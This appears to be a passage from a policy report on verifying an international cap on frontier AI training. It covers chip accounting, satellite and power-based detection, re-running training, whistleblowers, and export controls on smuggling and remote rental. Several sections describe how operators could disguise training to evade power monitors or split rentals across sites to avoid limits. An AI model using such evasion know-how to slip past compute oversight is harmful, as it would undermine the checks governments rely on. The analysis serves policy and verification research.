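Governments would learn of most existing chips from their owners' declarations. Each government would compare the declarations with several years of sales records from chip designers and server makers. If a company had bought 50,000 chips and declared 40,000, inspectors would ask about the other 10,000. They would also use satellite images, electricity records and tips from staff to find more places to visit. Scher and colleagues note that a large data centre is unmistakable from the inside.

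Epoch AI has searched for chips using only public information. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it located facilities holding about 3 million (15%) of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. It separately traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners, some of which were small known companies and some unknown.

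The 15% is a poor guide to what inspectors would find. Epoch AI looked only for large sites and had no right to enter buildings or demand records, so an official search should do much better. But most of the owners it studied weren't hiding anything, and some advertise their data centres. The ownership figure is also little help in locating chips, because more than 12 million had a known owner but no known building.

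Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million chips, leaving around a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. A million chips would be enough for several frontier training runs, but the missing chips probably belong to many different owners. The bound assumes that the traced owners still have the chips they bought.

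#### What satellites can see

A data centre with 10,000 H100s produces about 10 megawatts of heat. The operator needs cooling towers or large chillers to remove it, and these look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. The cooling for 1,000 H100s looks like the equipment on a hospital or supermarket. A building with 100 H100s has nothing distinctive on the outside.

In one test, an image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. This was a single open study with a small sample, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think governments could have satellite monitoring ready within a year, but doubt that it could distinguish AI data centres from other kinds. Inspectors would therefore have to visit the candidates.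 They could feasibly visit every data centre above 10 megawatts, of which there are an estimated 335 to 1,325 worldwide, though this is probably an undercount. At 1 megawatt, there could be up to 30,000.

The 10-megawatt threshold will also correspond to more computing power as chips improve. If a new chip did twice as much work per watt as the H100, a 10-megawatt site would have the computing power of 20,000 H100s.

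Whether satellites are good enough depends on the training cap. The drafts that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set caps between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP. The table uses the sustained speed assumed earlier, 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per chip.

| Training cap | Chips needed to reach it in 100 days | Time needed with 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 290,000 | 7.9 years |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,900 | 29 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 290 | 3 days |

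To exceed the highest cap within a few months, a cheater would need a site that satellites would be very likely to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state would struggle to hide even 100,000 chips, though they don't rule it out. Exceeding the lowest cap takes too few chips for satellites to find. A training run that small is far behind today's frontier, but this will remain true only while algorithms stay roughly as they are.

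#### How quickly the search has to work

Scher and colleagues would start with the largest clusters. They assume that chips work about 2.5 times as fast as in the table above.

| Chips in the cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Deadline for registering it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

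Inspectors would reach all but the largest clusters shortly before those clusters could finish a forbidden run that began when the agreement did. Governments would have to know about the largest clusters beforehand, and those are the easiest to find. The schedule is tight for small clusters because inspectors would have just over three months to find every group of 100 chips, and satellites can't see groups that small.

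Inspectors would depend more on whistleblowers to detect cheating at small sites. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests paying them as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The commission gives whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. But small sites have fewer employees who could report them.

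Inspectors would also need the right to enter a suspicious building at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand such an inspection anywhere in another member's territory, without a right of refusal, but no member has ever done so. These visits can expose military sites that have nothing to do with the agreement, which gives every government a reason not to be the first to demand one. Governments can also use satellite surveillance, which doesn't need the other side's consent.

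### Checking what known chips are doing

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors of a known data centre have to establish both whether each declared job was what the operator claimed and whether the declared jobs account for everything the chips did.

#### Re-running parts of a training run

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed answering the first question with records. Each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in its memory. The developer keeps a record of the training run that produced those weights, including the training data, their order, and copies of the model saved during the run. An inspector chooses a stretch of the run, repeats the training steps from the saved copy at its start, and compares the result with the next saved copy. If they don't match, the record is false.

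An inspector could catch a very large run by reading snapshots from a few chips. A run of Grok 4's size would occupy 145,000 of the roughly 52 million H100-equivalents extrapolated for the end of 2026. If the inspector read snapshots from about 1,070 randomly chosen chips, there would be a 95% chance that at least one chip was part of that run. For the same chance of catching a run on 290 chips, the inspector would have to read snapshots from about 540,000 chips. Both figures assume that the inspector can choose from all chips and that the snapshots are genuine. Older chips may lack the security features needed to guarantee that their snapshots are genuine.

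The inspector can't repeat the whole run and expect to get the same model. *SciCheck* (2026) explains that two runs with different random starting weights end with different models, even when nobody cheats. A short stretch from a fixed starting point is reproducible apart from small numerical differences. These arise partly because developers optimise their software for speed, and making it exactly repeatable would slow it down. *OVIG* (2026) therefore describes a check that tolerates differences caused by the type of hardware rather than by cheating. Cryptographic proofs could avoid the need to repeat any training, but they still require too much computation for routine use on large models.

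This method has progressed from a proposal to working tests on small models. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) combine quick tests of a model's behaviour with occasional re-runs of parts of its training. They report little extra work for the developer on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. Frontier models are far larger, and repeating just 1% of a run of Grok 4's size would occupy about 1,450 chips for 100 days.

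Inspection could seriously compromise a developer's secrets, because the inspector needs the weights, the training data and the code. The developer could limit this by handing over only hashes during the run. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. When the inspector questions a stretch of the run, the developer loads the real files into a small cluster that both sides guard. The cluster recomputes the hashes, repeats the training steps and reports only whether everything matches. Baker and colleagues say that such clusters still have to be built.

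#### Measuring power and network traffic

Re-running a declared job doesn't reveal an undeclared one. Electricity use can, because training and running a finished model draw power in different patterns.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 during 930 five-second recordings. Their software distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy, including on models it had not encountered before. They then disguised training in four ways. For three of the four, an improved version of the software still detected at least 99% of the training.

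*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor that records only the permitted work and treats anything different as suspicious. Unlike software that has to learn what training looks like, it doesn't require inspectors to anticipate every disguise. In a test on one H200, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within permitted work, usually after about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

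The method depends on a reliable recording of the permitted work. If the recording leaves out some of that work, the monitor raises constant alarms and inspectors know something is wrong. But the monitor can miss training without any warning if the operator corrupts the recording. Inspectors can test the monitor by running some training themselves, but that doesn't expose every kind of corruption. They would therefore have to control the chips while making the recording, which is more intrusive than attaching a sensor.

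One false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would also be too many if inspectors responded to each chip separately, because a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Large training runs use many chips at once, so inspectors could choose to respond only when thousands of sensors raised an alarm together. They would then be less likely to notice a run on a few hundred chips.

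A meter on the site's main power supply would be simpler to install. Chips in a large training run exchange results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms in 1% of cases. Only one of the eight disguises they tried worked against their detector, and a day of observation still caught at least 87% of the runs that used it. In small-scale tests, that disguise also multiplied the compute needed to train a model by roughly two to four.

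All the power data in that study came from simulations. The meter also detects only the rhythm, so other work with a similar rhythm can set it off. Still, if real sites behave at all like the simulated ones, inspectors could find a large training run on known chips within days, far less than the 12-month response window in Gan's main example.

Baker and colleagues would also use power readings to estimate a site's total work and compare it with the declared jobs. A site with 100,000 chips can do about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. If the estimate is uncertain by 5%, the operator could leave about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP undeclared without anyone noticing. That amount is negligible under a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP but is 17 times the cap proposed by Scher and colleagues.

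Inspectors could also monitor the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that would compute hashes of everything entering or leaving. The inspectors would receive only the hashes, and the operator could see exactly what they received. If they later questioned some of the traffic, the operator would have to produce the original data for a check in a secure facility. The device would make it hard to send a secretly trained model out of the building unnoticed, though it would not prevent the training itself. It exists only as a specification, but the designers think a few engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months. It would work only if data had no other way out, so inspectors would need to search the building for other connections.

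#### Inspectors and staff

Until such tools are reliable, inspectors would have to be on site, as the draft by Scher and colleagues provides. The United States has done something similar with nuclear power since 1978, when its regulator began stationing inspectors full-time at every plant. If inspectors couldn't tell what some chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off, and the inspectors would check that they stayed off. Koopmanschap and Barten regard a complete shutdown of the site as the last resort. A shutdown would work with any chip, but it would also end the permitted services that made the agreement tolerable to the owners.

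| Method | Readiness on 2025–26 evidence | What the inspected party reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Re-running training | Tested on models of up to 2 billion weights | Weights, data and code, unless a shared secure cluster does the checking |
| Current sensor on each chip | Tested on single chips | When each chip trains, and examples of its permitted work |
| Power meter for a whole site | Tested in simulation | The site's pattern of power use |
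| Hashes of network traffic | Designed | Hashes, and original data for a secure check if challenged |
| Inspectors on site | Usable now, with shutdown as a fallback | Layout, equipment and security arrangements |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Usable now, but of uncertain effectiveness | Whatever the staff know |

In July 2025, Baker and colleagues judged that operators could probably get around the technical methods until researchers had made substantial progress, and that methods relying on people were closest to being ready. The 2026 work fills some of the gaps in the technical methods, but its tests were mostly on single chips, small models and simulated sites. An agreement signed soon would therefore have to rely on inspectors and whistleblowers, and the parties would have to reveal more secret information than if they signed after the technical methods had matured.

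### When the same capability needs fewer chips

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10,000 chips today, just enough for satellites to find the site. The table shows how many it would take later if algorithms kept improving and the training time stayed the same.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time until 16 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3,333 | 1,111 | 370 | 5.9 years |
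| 6-fold | 1,667 | 278 | 46 | 3.6 years |
| 16-fold | 625 | 39 | 2 or 3 | 2.3 years |

Even at the slowest rate, the site would be too small for satellites to find reliably within a year. The last column matters because Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep 16 H100-equivalents without monitoring.

For their draft, they use the historical average of 3-fold a year, but they also warn that progress can come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, alone reduced the computing needed by a factor of 7.2. One more jump of that size on top of three years at the average rate would bring the total gain to 194-fold, about the same as a steady 6-fold a year. Reaching 16-fold a year would take two or three such jumps in three years, which seems unlikely unless AI systems greatly speed up the research.

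These rates may not apply to a small hidden project. Scher cites evidence that the benefit of several of the most important innovations depends on the size of the training run. If these innovations help large runs more than small ones, a cheater with a few hundred chips would gain less than average. But faster chips and training methods that work over slow connections would make the project easier to hide.

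A fixed cap would also permit more capable models each year as training became more efficient. If efficiency rose 3-fold a year, in about 5.7 years a lawful run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match what a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the size of Grok 4's, achieves today. If it rose 6-fold a year, this would take about 3.5 years. The parties could lower the cap every year, but they would then have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips. If they started with groups of 16 H100s and efficiency rose 3-fold a year, they would have to monitor single chips after two and a half years, and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

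This is why their draft restricts research as well, although they admit this is controversial and normally a bad idea. Research could also lead to a different kind of AI that needs far fewer chips, and a training cap would do little against that.

### Checking limits on research

Scher lists 28 ways to help enforce such restrictions but leaves aside exactly which research a government should ban. The small number of people who can do this research helps inspectors. There are probably thousands or tens of thousands of them, and many work for companies that governments already know.

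Those companies would have to accept monitoring. An AI system could read their code and experiment records and report only signs of forbidden research, so human inspectors would not see trade secrets. The inspectors would still need to know that the system saw all the code and that nobody had tricked it. Inspectors could also station auditors at each company, or have several employees from different departments sign a statement that it was doing no forbidden work. Signed statements are cheap, but Scher thinks they would be useless against a highly competent adversary.

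Inspectors can also look for signs of cheating in large monitored data centres. Someone who develops a better algorithm in secret will probably want to use it on many chips. If inspectors review the code of every large training run, they can look for methods that were unknown when the agreement began. If new models keep getting better without more computing, someone has probably also continued the research. That would justify an investigation but wouldn't prove a violation, because nobody can predict a model's abilities precisely from what went into it.

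Scher relies mainly on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to find secret projects. Governments could start using both, along with interviews and signed statements, without inventing anything. Methods that check what chips are doing need much more development. Even when those methods work, a forbidden experiment can look like permitted training, so inspectors would have to understand its purpose.

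A ban might slow research even if inspectors missed some of it, because most companies and investors obey the law. Scher guesses that effort would fall to between 1 and 10% of its earlier level, and calls the figure speculative. If it fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, a 3-fold yearly gain in efficiency would shrink to about 12%. After three years, a capability that takes 10,000 chips today would still take about 7,200, instead of the 370 it would take without the slowdown. Progress might slow less if the people who kept going were the most capable.

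A government could use the same powers to suppress legitimate research or watch its critics. Scher considers whistleblower programmes the least open to this kind of abuse. Searches of homes and computers are much more dangerous, and Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, should approve them.

Secret data centres are the hardest problem for research limits too. According to a study that Scher cites, about half of the algorithmic innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep sixteen unmonitored. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need more chips to test its results. It currently needs human experts too, and any of them might reveal the project. If AI systems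 learn to do the research themselves, a secret project could need only chips, and inspectors would have far fewer people to interview.

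## Keeping chips from buyers outside the agreement

Frontier training would continue even if every member of an agreement kept its promises, if a developer outside it could get enough chips. An outsider can buy chips through a middleman, rent them in another country or make its own. American-led export controls on China have faced all three problems since October 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says the controls aim to restrict China's ability to buy or make advanced chips.

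These controls are easier to agree on than a training cap, because the suppliers restrict a rival rather than themselves. But China is unusually hard to keep chips from because it has its own chip designers and fabs, which few other likely outsiders have. If China joined an agreement, the members would mostly have to keep chips from smaller states and private groups.

### Matching controls on chipmaking machines

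Refusing to sell chips achieves little if the buyer can get the machines needed to make them. Besides ASML, the main suppliers of these machines include Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan. When the United States restricted its own suppliers in October 2022, it risked that foreign competitors would take over their Chinese sales and that Chinese fabs would continue much as before.

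Japan's controls on 23 types of equipment took effect in July 2023. The Dutch controls on ASML's more advanced machines followed in September, almost eleven months after the American ones. That delay is most of the 12-month response window in Gan's main example, and it gave Chinese chipmakers time to stock up on machines.

Each government gave up some of its firms' sales to a large customer. ASML had never shipped an EUV machine to China, so the new Dutch loss was in lithography machines that use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, an older technology than EUV.

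The three sets of rules differed in form. Japan and the Netherlands listed machines that need an export permit and did not name China. The American rules name China, and also cover finished chips and some work by American staff. In October 2023 the United States added equipment for making certain chips below 16 nanometres, apparently to match the Japanese and Dutch restrictions, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023).

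The American and Dutch control lists still differed. From late 2023, the United States required American licences to send some older ASML machines to advanced Chinese fabs, although the Dutch rules did not cover those machines. The Dutch government took over licensing them in September 2024. Three close allies with only a few firms to regulate therefore took almost two years to agree on which lithography machines to control.

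### A joint declaration and American orders

The United States sometimes acts without its allies' agreement. It claims authority over many foreign products made with American technology, and it can also withhold the American machines that foreign chipmakers need. In 2025 it withdrew an exemption that had let TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix freely send such machines to their plants in China. *How the US exerts controls over foreign chipmakers in China* (Liu, 2025) cites estimates that SK Hynix made about 35% of its DRAM there. The Commerce Department said it would license the plants to keep operating but not to expand or upgrade. South Korean firms would bear much of the cost of this American decision.

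The United States launched Pax Silica, its attempt at a broader partnership, in December 2025 with Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The partnership aims to make technology supply chains more secure, and many other countries have since joined. Its American leader, Jacob Helberg, said in June 2026 that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026).

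On 15 November 2026, ten members signed the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) prints in full. They called protecting sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure a "shared endeavor" and planned five working groups. But the declaration lists no controlled goods, sets no penalties, and doesn't commit any signatory to refusing a sale. The members agreed to cooperate in enforcing their "respective policies", so each member keeps its own policies.

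Of the five places Belfield considers essential to the chip supply chain, only the United States, Japan and South Korea signed the AI supply chain security declaration that day. UA.News' *US and nine countries sign AI supply chain security declaration* reports that the Netherlands was expected to sign a week later. Taiwan, where TSMC is based, did not sign.

China objected to closed and exclusive groups in AI, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The State Department had said at Pax Silica's launch that it was not meant to isolate any one country.

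The United States can evidently welcome a country as a partner in Pax Silica without trusting it to control its own re-exports. Within days of Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signing the declaration, a new BIS rule, effective on 19 November, required licences for advanced chips going to both countries. BIS included Singapore because it saw a higher-than-normal risk that chips sent there would end up somewhere else. Many Israeli chip designers also faced immediate disruption, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

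### What foundries may assume about a design

A Chinese company that cannot buy Nvidia's chips could design its own and have a foreign foundry make them. To refuse the order, the foundry would have to recognise the design as an AI chip, and the customer has a reason to describe it as something else. In 2024, TSMC stopped supplying the Chinese designer Sophgo after a chip it had made for that company turned up in a Huawei AI processor.

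BIS responded in January 2025 with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*. The rule requires a foundry to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless someone qualified vouches for it. This applies to chips made with 16- or 14-nanometre or newer technology, if they have enough transistors. The rule originally gave foundries three ways to overcome the presumption.

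The November 2026 rule removes two of these routes for designers that are in, or have a parent company in, China and certain other countries. Such a designer must now generally have approved or authorised status itself, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Designers in most allied countries can still use the other routes, so Tom's Hardware's summary of the change as ending foundries' reliance on performance specifications supplied by the customer is too broad (Morales, 2026, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*).

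By 22 November, Nikkei Asia had reported that TSMC had paused several shipments, including some for designers outside China, to check them against the rule. TSMC had not confirmed this, according to The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026). If the report is right, one government's rule affected the world's main AI chip foundry within three days of taking effect, much less time than it took three governments to match their lists of machines.

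This fast approach burdened people who were not making AI chips. Manufacturers have used 16- and 14-nanometre technology for about ten years, and the chips go into phones, televisions and cars. A narrower presumption would spare more of those customers, but a designer with something to hide could avoid it more easily.

### Nvidia's rules for its customers

Nvidia has also tightened its own checks on buyers, under pressure from the US government. Most of what is publicly known about these checks comes from anonymous sources.

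In July 2026, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had created a list of approved buyers in Asia and more than halved the number of customers there who could buy its AI chips. Reuters relayed the report in *Nvidia halves Asia buyer list in China chip crackdown, FT reports* but could not immediately verify it. Many of the companies removed were small cloud providers, which could reapply after making changes. Nvidia's staff reportedly visited data centres, checked contracts and interviewed the people who would use the chips.

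Nvidia would learn much more from these checks than from an order form. It might find, for instance, that a supposed data centre is an empty building. The checks would help less against an owner who moves the chips a month later.

In August, the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia had told some cloud companies to rent its chips only to customers it approved. The condition, which the report did not connect to China, was part of a programme in which Nvidia helped such companies borrow money in return for a share of their revenue. Some cloud companies objected that they should choose their own customers. Some Nvidia employees also feared antitrust scrutiny, according to Mint's *Nvidia pauses revenue-sharing deals with AI cloud companies*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash* reports that Nvidia denied pausing the programme.

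On 3 November, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia was telling cloud companies to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers. The instruction applied worldwide, but only to new contracts. Nvidia's sales staff delivered it orally, and nobody has produced a written version. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the instruction, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia caps Chinese cloud customers at 49%, FT reports* (2026). The company said American policy "encourages" cloud providers to take business from "everywhere they can", in a statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers*.

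| Reported in 2026 | Measure | Reach | Nvidia's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Approved-buyer list | Asian customers, with tougher checks in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan | No immediate comment |
| August | Rent only to approved customers | Some cloud companies in a financing programme | Denied pausing the programme |
| November | At least 51% of services to non-Chinese customers | New contracts worldwide | Neither confirmed nor denied |

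Nvidia can change an unwritten rule without announcing it, and Chinese customers have no document to complain about. But an auditor couldn't check compliance with the rule, and other members of an agreement would have to take Nvidia's word for what it had told its customers.

The 51% rule would also allow much training. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could rent 49,000 of them to Chinese developers. At the speed assumed earlier, those chips would complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about 296 days.

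Nvidia could accept such limits without losing much revenue while chips were scarce, because it could sell any chips it withheld from one buyer to another. A slump would better test its commitment, because rejecting an order might then leave chips unsold.

### The profit in a smuggled server

In the cartels Stigler studied, the producer was the one tempted to cheat. Chip smuggling can tempt a dealer much more than the producer, because the dealer collects the difference between the lawful price and the price in China. Nvidia earns the same on a chip it sells at the lawful price whether or not the chip is later smuggled.

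The difference can be large. Tom's Hardware describes a thriving black market and says that even Nvidia's older servers have tripled in value. Suppose a dealer buys a server for $300,000 and can sell it in China for $900,000. If officials seize a fraction *p* of all shipments and the dealer loses only the goods, the expected profit per server is

$900,000 × (1 − *p*) − $300,000.

Smuggling servers is profitable on average until officials seize two-thirds of shipments. If dealers also pay a fine of $2.1 million for each server seized, that threshold falls to one-fifth. Prison might deter them at an even lower rate. Inspecting two-thirds of all servers in transit would be a huge task, so enforcement has to rely on penalties and on investigating companies that buy unusually many servers.

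One such investigation led to charges in March 2026 against a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two employees. Prosecutors accused them of arranging to smuggle $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to China through a front company in Southeast Asia, which shipped it from Taiwan, according to finanzen.at's *Exportstreit trifft NVIDIA* (2026). At the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100, $2.5 billion would buy about 81,000 chips, ignoring the cost of the rest of each server. If the accusation is accurate, one smuggling ring moved enough hardware to complete a frontier training run of Grok 4's size in six months.

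The alleged route also shows why inspectors would have to track chips beyond the server maker, which is a legitimate customer but handles many chips meant for other people's data centres.

Smaller diversions are discovered partly by luck. In October 2026, a report linked 32 restricted B300 chips to the state-owned China Telecom because someone had left a monitoring tool exposed on the internet. Those chips have about as much computing power as 109 H100s, by the measure American export rules use. That is far too little for a training run of Grok 4's size in any reasonable time, but a hundred H100s could reach the cap proposed by Scher and colleagues in less than a year.

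Whether Nvidia should have noticed more is in dispute. According to CBS News' *Petition to bring back Jensen Huang as Nvidia CEO*, Huang resigned as chief executive in November, and days later Treasury Secretary Bessent said it remained to be seen whether the company had deliberately overlooked signs that some buyers were shell companies, often based in Singapore. Bessent did not present evidence that Nvidia had known.

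Producers such as Nvidia have a financial incentive not to investigate large buyers, because they may lose the orders. If Nvidia refused a $2.5 billion order made up entirely of its chips, and no one else wanted them, it would lose $1.75 billion in gross profit at a 70% margin. A sold-out producer would lose far less because it could sell the chips to someone else, but it would still have to pay for the investigation and risk offending an honest customer. Making producers liable for chips that go missing would give them a reason to investigate buyers more closely.

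Governments don't always want to look for smuggling either. Business Today reports that President Trump ordered a crackdown on suspected chip smuggling in November, the third time in 2026 that he had authorised such action. His commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, reportedly opposed it. BIS is part of Lutnick's department, but its press statement on the November rule says the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Other members of an agreement might be unsure which part of the American government would carry out its commitments.

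### Renting chips in another country

Chinese companies that rent chips abroad avoid the risk of smuggling because the chips never enter China. As controls tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, partly because data centres there served Chinese customers. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes a widespread belief in the mid-2020s that Chinese companies could lawfully rent chips they were forbidden to buy.

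BIS rejects that belief. An October 2023 rule restricted exports "for an entity" with headquarters in China, and BIS now says the rule always covered a foreign data centre if a Chinese company was its main remote user and used more than half of its computing. BIS has advised companies that violated the rule under this interpretation to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says such claims about past rentals can be contested. Nvidia's reported 51% rule would keep most data centres within BIS's limit, although Nvidia has not explained the figure.

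The November rule is much stricter than a limit of half. It requires a licence to supply chips to any foreign data centre that the supplier knows will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is its rated speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with, and the rule adds up the scores of all the chips involved.

| Chip | Approximate score | Chips needed to exceed the limit |
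|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

In the data centre with 100,000 H100s, Chinese customers could use 757 without a licence, compared with 49,000 under Nvidia's reported rule. In 100 days, 757 chips would complete about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly 1/190 of Grok 4's estimated training compute. The limit would therefore stop a run of Grok 4's size at any single site, but it would still allow a run above the training cap of 10²⁴ FLOP proposed by Scher and colleagues.

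A developer could try to rent 757 chips at each of about 190 sites. BIS anticipated this and adds together the chips at data centres that share work, even if only digital links connect them. A supplier must also find out who owns or controls a data centre's customers. If the data centre refuses to provide enough information, BIS will presume that the supplier knew about the restricted use.

Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit can continue to do so for 90 days from 19 November, but must get a licence by 17 February 2027. That is more than enough time to complete a training run like Grok 4's under an old contract, if the site is large enough. An agreement that needs to stop training quickly would need a shorter transition.

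The rule also exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as software that suggests products to online shoppers. To use the exemption, the company must file a report and use the computing only for that purpose, and someone would have to check how the computing is used.

A larger gap is in the United States itself. The November rule doesn't cover a Chinese company that rents chips in an American data centre, because those chips have not been exported. The US government has much better access to a data centre in Virginia than to one in Malaysia, so it could probably stop a forbidden run there, but it would still need the legal authority to do so and a way to find out about the run.

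Host countries can help with that. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The new American rule gives Malaysia an incentive to enforce the disclosure requirement, because BIS is considering import restrictions and other penalties for countries that tolerate evasion.

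The United States took just over four years, from October 2022 to November 2026, to write an explicit and general limit on renting chips abroad. Drafters of an agreement could copy that limit from the start. But outsiders would then look for other routes, and closing those might take at least as long.

### Making chips in China

Once a Chinese fab has the machines and materials it needs, no foreign supplier can control who gets its chips. The main Chinese producers are Huawei in AI chips, SMIC in fabrication and CXMT in DRAM.

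Huawei, SMIC and CXMT have small shares of world production. Huawei accounted for about 3% of the AI computing power shipped in late 2025. SMIC has 5.4% of contract chipmaking, but that figure covers every kind of chip, so it is a poor guide to SMIC's share of AI processors. CXMT aims for 30% of the DRAM market by 2030 and is planning a sixth large plant, according to a Tom's Hardware headline. It may not reach that target, and HBM is harder to make than ordinary DRAM.

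Even a small share of the world's AI chips could be enough to train a frontier model. The 132,000 H100-equivalents that Huawei shipped in the last quarter of 2025 could in principle complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about 110 days. Huawei's customers would have to use all of them for that run alone, and the chips would have to work together as efficiently as assumed for H100s, which is generous.

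The controls on machines are meant to keep that output from growing quickly. A fab without EUV machines can still print some fine patterns by exposing the same layer several times with DUV machines. This takes longer, and each exposure is another chance to ruin the chip. Suppose a chip has 20 demanding layers and each exposure succeeds 99% of the time. Then 82% of chips work with one exposure per layer, but only 45% work with four. If lithography is the bottleneck, making four times as many exposures would also cut the number of chips a machine can process to a quarter, so its output of working chips would fall by about 86%.

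These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why older machines can make advanced chips only at high cost and in limited numbers. A determined government can still increase output by paying for more machines and accepting the waste. That is one reason the allies argued for so long about ASML's older models, and why servicing the machines already in China has become an issue in Congress.

### Did the controls slow China down?

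Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled or rented chips. They pay high prices for smuggled servers and rent chips in other countries, which they would have little reason to do if they could buy enough of the chips they wanted at home. This suggests that export controls have kept Chinese developers short of compute, though it doesn't show how many chips they would have bought without the controls.

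Critics reply that the controls created a protected market for Chinese producers. Mark MacCarthy of the Brookings Institution argued in June 2026 that the United States had already lost China's market for AI chips. The American government had relaxed its policy in January, when BIS began reviewing licence applications for the H200 case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. The conditions published in the Federal Register included a cap on sales to China at half of a product's sales for use in the United States. In May, the American government approved sales to ten Chinese companies. According to MacCarthy, China's authorities then told those companies not to buy because repeated changes in American rules had destroyed their trust.

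MacCarthy's example is good evidence that Beijing wants its companies to stop depending on Nvidia. It is weaker evidence that Chinese chips can replace Nvidia's, because a government can order companies to use worse chips. Beijing had been supporting its chip industry for years before the controls began, so the controls can't explain all of the industry's growth. The controls probably made that support more urgent and gave Chinese chipmakers customers who had fewer alternatives.

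Both sides could be right about different periods. Suppose that without controls, an outsider would import chips equivalent to 5 million H100s a year and make none. Controls stop all imports, and the outsider starts making 0.5 million a year, roughly Huawei's rate in late 2025, then doubles its output every year. In this example, the controls cause all of the domestic growth, an assumption that favours the critics.

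| End of year | Total without controls | Total with controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 million | 0.5 million |
| 3 | 15 million | 3.5 million |
| 5 | 25 million | 15.5 million |
| 6 | 30 million | 31.5 million |

The controls leave the outsider with less than a quarter as many chips after three years as it would have had without them, but slightly more after six. If its output grew by 50% a year instead of doubling, it would take ten years to end up with more. Controls can therefore support a pause of two or three years even if they eventually strengthen the outsider's industry. They are less suited to Plan A, in which a five-year pause begins six years after the deal.

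The example also shows that controls can slow an outsider without stopping it. After one year under controls, the outsider has 0.5 million H100-equivalents, enough for three runs of Grok 4's size at once. If the earlier extrapolation holds, real Chinese companies would have about 2.6 million at the end of 2026, enough for almost 18 such runs. The US controls may have preserved a large American lead, which was one of their purposes, but an agreement to stop frontier training everywhere would work only if outsiders had too few chips for even one frontier run.

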